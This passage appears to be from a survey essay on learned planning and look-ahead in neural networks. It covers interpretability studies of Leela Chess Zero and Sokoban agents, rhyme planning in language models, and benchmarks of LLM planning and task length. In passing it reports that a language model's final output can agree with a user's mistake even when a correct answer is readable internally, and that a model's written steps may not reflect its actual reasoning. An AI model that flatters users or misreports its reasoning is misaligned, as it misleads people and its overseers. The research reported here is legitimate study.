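These early results could easily have misled a forecaster into concluding that a program should learn as little as possible. Morph's basic way of choosing a move was not the problem. One version of Chessformer chooses moves the same way and plays far better, because it has a much more capable network and learned from games that Leela had played with search. Levinson had restricted Morph to one ply to keep it close to theories of human thought. This also kept it from learning from the results of deeper searches, which later proved to be excellent training data.

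*Morph* (1991), a guide to the chess program from Levinson's group, observes that search programs essentially throw away everything they find out while evaluating the game tree. AlphaZero's training later used some of that information by combining learning with the deeper search that Morph's designers had avoided.

In the 1990s, a forecaster had good reasons to expect learning to become important in chess but little basis for predicting when. What DeCoste called "near-term" turned out to be about 20 years. A single weak program like Morph could not show whether learning had reached its limit or needed more data and computing power. To find out, researchers would have had to train the same kind of program with increasing amounts of both and measure how much its play improved.

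## Do trained networks look ahead internally?

Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays strongly even without external search, but its strength does not show how it chooses moves. It might compute future moves within its layers, or it might recognize features of the current position that usually go with good moves. Since 2024, researchers have examined the internals of several networks to find out which they do.

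### What would count as evidence

A network that looks ahead has to represent future moves somewhere in its calculations. Researchers should be able to decode those moves before the network plays them, and altering those representations should change what it plays.

Each layer of a network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as the square where a piece will land two plies later. If the probe predicts accurately on new positions, the activations contain that information, unless the probe has learned to compute it. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random settings, or on the board position alone, and compare the results.

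Activation patching can show that a network uses the information a probe finds, which even a successful probe cannot show by itself. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with a pawn missing, in which a different move is best. Then they run the original position again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the altered copy. If the network now gives the right move a lower probability, its choice depended on something stored at that place. A simpler test, ablation, sets some of the network's internal values to zero.

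### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues used all of these methods on a version of Leela with 109 million parameters. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and it suits this kind of study because each layer keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers needed positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those in which a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the winning moves more than a 10 percent chance. They also removed puzzles that Leela did not solve confidently and those where the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained.

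In one position, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. The rook move is the third ply. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on the information it stores for h4.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues added, removed or moved one piece in each puzzle. They chose changes that spoiled Leela's first move but barely affected the tiny network's preferences, so simple pattern matching would probably miss the difference. Patching the third ply's landing square in layer 10 then had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For comparison, they patched the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first ply's landing square, which were bound to matter. The most influential of these in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from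 50 to only 37 percent.

The third ply's square mattered most in the middle layers and the first ply's square in the last ones. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, L12H12, that helps explain this shift. Attention heads pass information between squares, and L12H12 often passes it from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's. A single number controls the strength of that connection in a given position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent, although the network has about 1.5 million such numbers.

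Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third ply was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's new square, which should hide what the rook would do there. In 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of intervention had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces made little difference.

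Finally, a probe identified the third ply with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a random network. The 92 percent applies only to the selected puzzles, which Leela solves and which each have one clearly best line. No probe could do so well in an ordinary position with several reasonable continuations.

The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first piece moved to, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles. The study therefore shows that Leela uses information about future moves in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in a whole game. It also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so it did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

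### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the same network on longer puzzles. Probes could still identify the squares pieces moved to on the fifth and seventh plies, but their accuracy fell with distance. By the seventh ply it was low, though still better than for a random network. This is about as far ahead as anyone has detected look-ahead in Leela, while some of the combinations that interested Berliner were 19 plies long.

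The effect of patching a future square depended more on the kind of position than on the distance. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere, but small when the player recaptured on the same square. This held whether the moves came at the start of the line or two plies later, so Leela seems to apply one mechanism at several distances instead of a separate rule for each. L12H12 was most active in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a neighboring head was more active in others.

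Cruz also tested 609 positions where Leela gave two moves almost equal probability. Patching the landing square of the third ply in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So its choice between two moves depends partly on what could follow each, which is closer to search than following a single line.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question without choosing in advance which squares to examine. They broke down the calculations of a newer Leela network into many small features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. Then they found the 100 features that most affected each of the two moves Leela ranked highest. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features, or 7 percent of all the features in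 either set. When Leela ranked one move far above the other, the overlap was under 2 percent.

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. The overlap figures show that Leela handles the moves largely separately, but a network that judged each move by its immediate appearance could do that too. Their case studies are more informative about how the features work. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, less than it gives a quieter pawn capture. When the researchers switched on the feature for a square defended by the enemy rook at h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent, as it should if the rook really defended that square.

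Lin and colleagues also found why Leela had not given the mating move a higher probability. White has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. When they suppressed the feature that detects this pawn, the move's probability rose to 90.6 percent. They concluded that Leela was giving too much weight to defense.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines a different kind of depth, which is how far into the network the important layers are. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players at a rating the user chooses. Litman raised this rating from 700 to 2500 and removed each attention head in turn to see which ones mattered. Heads in later layers mattered more at higher ratings. For knight forks, the average shift toward later layers was 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network.

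The study does not measure whether stronger players look further ahead. Litman notes that human experts plan more deeply than novices, but a later layer in a network is only a later stage in the calculation. Even blunders and quiet moves shifted toward later layers, and mates in three moves shifted no more than mates in one. The study does show that a network can change how it processes a position without any change to its weights.

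### Solutions that Leela finds and then overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether Leela plays the moves its look-ahead finds. To see what it preferred at each stage, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and read off a move from what was left. This technique, the logit lens, let them play the layers against one another. The ratings use the scale on which Leela's full policy network scored 2292 in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues:

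| Last layer in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The early ratings may understate what those layers have computed, since the network normally processes their results further before it chooses a move. Unexpectedly, in many puzzles the lens ranked the right move first in a middle layer, but the move lost its lead by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 difficult puzzles that Leela solved. They kept only puzzles where Leela, given the right first move, assigned a probability above 50 percent to each of its remaining moves in the solution.

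About 87 percent of the puzzles with forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 68 percent of the puzzles, Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one. In 97 percent, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so a one-ply search comparing the two would nearly always have picked the right move.

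Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether the middle layers had found these moves through look-ahead or by luck. A probe found the third ply with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. Patching the third ply's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the connection in L12H12 again lowered the right move's chances. Among the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led in layer 13, cutting that one connection took away the lead in 30 percent. So at least some of the forgotten solutions came from look-ahead, though in the other 70 percent the network may have relied on other connections or on simpler clues.

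The override happens late. In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still led after the last layer's attention step and fell behind only in the final step of the calculation. To find out what the late layers added, Sandmann and colleagues scored the moves each layer favored, using the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

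If this caution was why Leela lost the solutions, weakening it should bring them back. Using ordinary positions and no puzzles, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that made Leela give less weight to enemy threats. Shifting the activations in that direction at layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Shifting them in random directions helped much less.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved. The push recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore solutions the network had already found. Together, these figures imply that about 450 of Leela's 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Puzzles reward aggression, so Leela would solve more of them in any case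 if it played more aggressively. The experiment is good evidence that caution causes many of the overrides, but we should not read the 71.7 percent as the share of puzzles where caution overrode look-ahead.

### Why the algorithm does not guarantee the behavior

Look-ahead is only one of the influences on Leela's choice. Each layer adjusts the results of earlier layers, and the network plays the move rated highest after the last one. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Leela gives the correct first move a probability of 5.8 percent, which would fall to 1.0 percent without the L12H12 connection. Look-ahead makes the move about six times as likely, but the network's tendency to choose safer moves still has a stronger effect.

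Training put little pressure on Leela to remove this conflict. Giving up a piece is bad in most positions from its training games, so a general preference for safety improves its play. The final layer, where most of the overrides happen, adds about 600 rating points in ordinary games.

The positions in the forgotten puzzles most likely never came up in Leela's training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles. It gave the right move 93.1 percent of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught Leela to play the solutions, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that Leela had correctly learned to copy an overly cautious search. The full engine also recovers the forgotten solutions if it has enough time to search, although the final layer's low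 estimate makes this slower.

This makes a network's failures hard to interpret. Leela can look three plies ahead and still miss a mate in two, so a miss alone doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The finding about overrides may depend on details of Leela's design, since Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but investigated the cause in only one. They cite similar cases in language models, where a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but the model's final output agrees with a user's mistake.

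### Could it be pattern recognition?

Leela might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around the king makes h4 an important square and a knight sacrifice on g6 a good move, without connecting the two as a sequence of moves. A probe could then still find h4, and patching the activations at h4 would change Leela's choice of move. Cruz concedes that his experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

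The experiments with attention heads are harder to explain with stored patterns. If Leela chose the knight sacrifice from a stored pattern, the choice would not obviously depend on where a rook could go from h4, but blocking exactly that information often ruins it. It would also be a strange coincidence if separate patterns for the third and fifth plies used the same head in the same way. These results suggest that Leela has learned something general about how moves follow one another.

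On the other hand, Leela's methods are much less uniform than a programmed search. They vary with the type of sacrifice and with whether the line ends in mate. For most positions, nobody has shown that look-ahead matters, and nobody has written down the procedure Leela follows. The best fit is a mixture of the two explanations, in which familiar patterns suggest a few lines and the network follows them for a short distance. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, which would separate the explanations better. Patterns from ordinary chess should often mislead it there, but a general way of following moves might still work.

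Another objection is that the network Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela, so programmers had already built look-ahead into the process that produced its training data. The network's own look-ahead is still real. The training data recorded how often the search had tried each move, but not which lines it had followed, so the network had to develop its own way of predicting the result. But the objection does limit what we can conclude about other systems. Training on the results of a search favors look-ahead unusually strongly, and the evidence from Leela doesn't show whether a network would develop it without a search to learn from.

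### Planning without a search to copy

Researchers can test whether a network looks ahead by training it on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless early move, such as pushing one into a corner, can make the level impossible. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, using rewards. The network had no search program, no search results to imitate and no built-in model of what each move would do.

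The network still behaved as if it planned. Showing it the opening position ten times before it had to move, which gave it extra time to calculate, raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. A collection of learned rules of thumb could produce this kind of behavior without planning, so later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes that read the network's plans for every square, including whether it will push a box off that square and in which direction. Drawn on the board, these plans form connected routes that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network starts on a direct route, then replaces it with a longer one because the first is blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

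The plans also control what the network does. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The network normally takes the short route. They then changed its activations to represent a plan that avoided the short route and started along the long one. The network followed the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of attempts on the player levels and 56 to 81 percent on the box levels, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of the same size worked much less often.

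These results meet all three of the study's conditions for planning, although the evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples. During training, the plans became readable at about the stage when the network began to benefit from extra time, as we would expect if it was using that time to plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it committed to a course of action. Training rewarded this behavior, which nobody had programmed.

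The most detailed account of how such a plan forms comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of grids with the same layout as the board. In some of these grids, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, so researchers can read the plan directly, without a probe. The network builds it as follows:

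1. It marks the first squares of a route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Fixed connections extend each route by a few squares at a time, preferring to go straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into them and erase it, so another route can take its place.
4. If two routes for one box remain, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

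Clearing these grids' memory between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while clearing the grids that do not store routes lowered it by 10.5 percent. Understanding the procedure also let the researchers extend it. After they made the connections that lengthen routes 40 percent stronger, a network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares solved a level of 40 by 40. This result is hard to explain as memory of familiar positions.

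The study also shows that a probe can be misleading. The researchers changed the network's action in 53 percent of cases by editing the grids that store the player's route. Edits based on an earlier probe worked in only 21 percent of cases, because that probe had also picked up numbers that correlate with the plan but aren't part of it.

Even this planner does not follow its training goal exactly. Training penalized it slightly for every step, so it should prefer short routes, but the strength of a route in its memory does not depend on length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a real example of a mesa-optimizer, AI safety researchers' term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

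The Sokoban evidence therefore answers the objection about copied searches, at least for one game. But the network's design helped a lot. Its memory matches the board square by square, and it runs its layers three times before every move, which suits a procedure that extends routes a little at a time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* reports some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leaves open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less tidy environment.

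### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models have a general-purpose design and write one word, or part of a word, at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They had it complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

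When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model often rewrote the whole line so that it led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. In the poem they examined most closely, the change worked only when made at the line break, not at any later word.

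This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the intended last word influenced the words before it. The word "like" came partly from the plan to reach "rabbit" through a comparison. But the task is much simpler than a chess puzzle, since the target word is less than a line away and there is no opponent. The experiments show that the model forms a goal and writes toward it. They offer less evidence that it compares the consequences of different plans, although it does consider more than one rhyme.

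Other researchers have since looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looks for a sign of the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, and for later words that lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they found that planning ability grew with size on simple tasks and that models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

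The two studies may differ because they set different standards. A model can represent the sound its line must end with early on, yet not select the word until the last moment. Hanna and Ameisen require a particular word or concept that shapes the text before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) raises the further question of where this information sits in a model and whether it moves as the model processes the text. The line break was the critical place in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but examining only that position could miss planning in a model that stores its plans elsewhere.

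The objection about imitation also applies to language models. They learn mostly from human writing, and people who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they reach it, so the training text contains the results of planning much as Leela's training data contains the results of search. Of the systems here, only the Sokoban networks learned to plan without examples from a planner. All the language models in these studies are small by the standards of late 2026. If latent planning keeps growing with size, as Hanna and Ameisen found in the range of sizes they tested, the largest models may plan further ahead than any of these experiments could detect.

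## Did forecasts about planning in language models repeat the chess pattern?

The dispute over whether language models can plan has mostly been about complete plans that a program can check, which is a harder test than choosing a rhyme a few words in advance. The leading sceptics have been Subbarao Kambhampati, an automated planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues. Their tests in 2023 showed that the models of the time planned very badly, and in February 2024 they argued that such models could not plan by themselves. Seven months later, OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the problems in their standard test.

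### What the sceptics measured

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on classical planning problems, which specify a starting state, a goal and the rules for each action. Most of its results come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves colored blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps: lift the yellow block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table, which was unnecessary but legal, so its six-step plan counted as correct.

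The standard set had 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans took 2 to 16 steps. A separate program checked that every step of each plan was legal and that the last one reached the goal. PlanBench also tested related skills, such as predicting the result of a series of actions and replanning after an unexpected change.

The researchers renamed everything to find out whether a model was planning or just recalling familiar text about blocks. One version used misleading words. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists "attack" for picking up a block, "feast" for unstacking and "harmony" for an empty hand. Another version used random strings. The prompt still gave all the rules, and a classical planner uses only those rules, so renaming makes no difference to it.

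GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the ordinary problems, 4.3 percent of those with misleading words and 2 percent of those with random strings. A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), put GPT-4's average across all domains at about 12 percent. Asking GPT-4 to write down the state before and after each step barely improved its score on the ordinary problems, but raised its score on those with misleading words to 9 percent. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score from 1 to about 20 percent.

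People would probably find the renamed problems harder too, so a drop alone does not show that GPT-4 was recalling plans. But when the researchers later told it what each new word meant in terms of blocks, it still solved only 10 percent of the problems. *Chasing Progress* reports that a model trained on ordinary planning problems solved none of the renamed ones and tended to ignore the new words and answer with ordinary block moves. Both results fit the sceptics' explanation well.

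### From a finding to a limit

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what the models do as "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct likely text word by word from their training data. A longer paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), combined findings about existing models with an argument about what any such model could do.

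The studies found that models at the time rarely produced valid plans and were no better at checking them. GPT-4 did worse on graph-coloring problems when it criticized its own solutions, because it sometimes rejected a correct answer and went on to a wrong one. Results like these are about the models tested, so later models can't overturn them.

The general argument was that a language model takes the same time to produce each word, however hard the question is, and therefore cannot be reasoning in a principled way. A fixed amount of computation per word does limit what a model can work out before it writes its first word. But a model that writes 10,000 words before answering does roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single word, and it can refer back to what it has written. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote. They made an exception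 for step-by-step prompts or training, which they said essentially change the nature of the original prompt or training, and the method that soon worked fell under that exception.

They came close to describing the method themselves. They wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism from a model unless its training included "corrections data". They also proposed having outside programs check a language model's plans and report the errors, and observed that the approved plans would make good training data. In their design, though, the checking stayed outside the model. Unlike most people in the 1989 survey about Kasparov, they attached no date to their claim.

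### What reasoning models did to the scores

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. The table compares o1-preview with GPT-4, the classical planner Fast Downward, and Llama 3.1 405B, which was the best of the ordinary language models on the standard problems. Only GPT-4 had a worked example in its prompt.

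| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% | $1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | $42.12 |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% | Almost nothing |

Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the ordinary problems. The model solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Of 100 impossible problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54.

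The researchers acknowledged that they had thought language models unlikely to achieve the kind of reasoning that planning requires. They classed o1 as a new type of system, a "large reasoning model", and kept their claim about ordinary language models. The footnote from February shows that they had made this distinction before the evidence went against them. But it is hard to defend as a difference in kind, because their own paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), describes reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 as language models with further training.

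Their practical advice held up better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) paired o1 with outside plan checkers, which improved its results further and guaranteed that any plan the combined system accepted was valid. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward and concluded that the models still needed a classical planner alongside them to perform consistently.

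Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, then set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The results, which now include the 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro, were:

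| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of tasks, since each solved more tasks than the other in four domains. In the domain about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power. R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory.

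Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming. Its written-out steps show that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. Recognition does not explain why Gemini did so well, though it could have helped it recall familiar strategies. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognized.

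Any valid plan counted, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a method that always works and needs no search. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator. Such plans show that a model can keep track of a changing situation over many steps, but not that it compared alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise accepts that language models can plan and examines how good their plans are.

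Some parts of planning may have improved much less than others. *ACPBench* (2024), a successor to PlanBench, breaks planning into separate kinds of question, and a harder version requires open-ended answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on the harder version. Larger models, and models that wrote out their steps, were better at judging which actions were possible and what each would change. They were hardly better at judging whether a situation could ever arise, or what every successful plan must achieve along the way. Eight models were able to keep files of visited states and dead ends, but for seven of them this gave no overall gain over ordinary written steps.

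In the same study, a probe trained on the models' activations could tell whether a proposed answer was valid with 66 percent accuracy, while the models' own answers to that question were 50 percent accurate. This resembles Leela's tendency to find a good move and then override it, although the probe was trained specifically for this task. The models were also far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest systems may not have this weakness.

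### How rewards can teach a model to check its work

Reasoning models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this in three steps: generate several attempts, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make successful reasoning more likely. For planning, the signal can come from a program that checks plans, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses this signal as a reward.

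Suppose a model checks its work in half of its attempts because it has learned from text in which people do so. Attempts with checks succeed 30 percent of the time and attempts without them 10 percent, so 75 percent of the successes contain checks. If training makes the model imitate its successes, without any instruction to check, the share of attempts with checks will rise to about 75 percent after one round, 90 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Its success rate will then have risen from 20 percent to about 29 percent.

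Rewards can reinforce other habits in the same way, such as returning to an earlier state after a dead end. But rewards can strengthen only habits that the model already shows at least occasionally. *On the Generalization Gap* cites studies in which this kind of training did not always improve a model's underlying reasoning.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe the process as shifting the "test" part of generate-and-test into the model. In 2024 the group guessed that o1 might work like AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. By their description, R1's training is simpler and uses no search tree. The model writes complete solutions, and a program checks the answers.

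A reasoning model searches much less systematically than a hand-written search such as alpha-beta. It may check one step and skip the next, lose track of the state, or give up on a line that would have worked, and it isn't guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. But it can use the same approach on problems for which nobody has written a search program, and it can take shortcuts, such as moving every block to the table in block-stacking problems.

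The steps a model writes are also an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model can succeed with steps that contain errors. Kambhampati and colleagues now consider it indisputable that writing steps improves performance, but object to treating the steps as readable reasoning. They point out that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and that DeepSeek added training to make the released version easier to read. A phrase such as "wait a minute" in a solution is therefore weak evidence that the model has reconsidered anything. Better evidence would come from changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, much as researchers changed Leela's activations.

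### Chess as a measured case

In chess, researchers can measure how well a language model plays without search and how much search adds. Schultz and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on game data. It reached a rating of 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations of an external search and 3209 with 2,000. They warn that the ratings for the versions with search are not accurate, because the scale comes from fast games and those versions were too slow to play at that speed.

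The model played better when it wrote itself a larger search tree. In a test on 5,980 positions, 99.6 percent of its trees had the requested shape. But the researchers had taught it this format with example trees scored by Stockfish, so it was carrying out a search that people had designed, whereas R1 had to develop its habits from rewards.

General-purpose models were still making elementary mistakes at chess in August 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition tournament. In one game from the final, printed in The Spectator, both sides played a sensible opening. Then o3 let Grok 4 capture its queen on move 12, and four moves later Grok 4 put its own queen where a knight could win it.

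Newer models play much better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested several of them alongside their own program, Queen. They rated each from 32 games against chess engines, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. They also measured how often each model avoided a serious mistake, meaning a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points:

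| Model | Rating | Sound first move, ordinary positions | Sound first move, puzzles | Whole line sound, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 97.1% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 53.5% | 35.6% |

Each rating is based on only 32 games and has a margin of error of more than 100 points, so the order of Gemini and Sol could be due to chance. More games would have been expensive, because Sol often cost over $15 a game.

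Gemini came within two percentage points of Queen at predicting full move sequences in puzzles, yet its rating was about 500 points lower. Error rates in ordinary positions help to explain the gap, because even small ones add up over a game, as they did for the selective programs of the 1970s. If mistakes were independent, Gemini would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 1 percent of games, and Queen would do so in 31 percent.

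Queen is a small language model connected to a Leela network. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square after a given series of moves. They then trained the model on explanations that Sol wrote, which brought its rating to 1782.

Seven more rounds of training raised the rating to 2697. In each round, Queen chose three promising moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language model combined the explanations, and the researchers discarded the result if Stockfish preferred Queen's original line. They then trained Queen on the remaining explanations. This resembles AlphaZero's cycle of search and learning, except that Queen learns from written explanations instead of visit counts.

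The Leela network was essential, at least early in training. The researchers repeated the initial training with a written description of the board in its place, and that version lost all 32 of its games. They list its rating as 514, but a player that loses every game has no meaningful rating. It should be compared with Queen's rating at the same stage, 1782, rather than Queen's final 2697. A version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board also lost every game. Neither version went through the seven later rounds, so nobody knows how much those rounds could have improved a model without Leela.

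Queen is weak evidence that language models can learn to plan at chess by themselves, since it contains a strong chess network and relied on Stockfish's evaluations during training. Gemini and Sol are better evidence because they are general models that played without a chess engine, although their makers may have trained them on chess too. Both play like good amateurs, well below the level of programs designed for chess.

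### Task length as an outcome trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress without regard to how a model works. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts this length at two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a doubling about every seven months.

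*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

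The measure was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR updated the set in January, but even the new one has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or longer.

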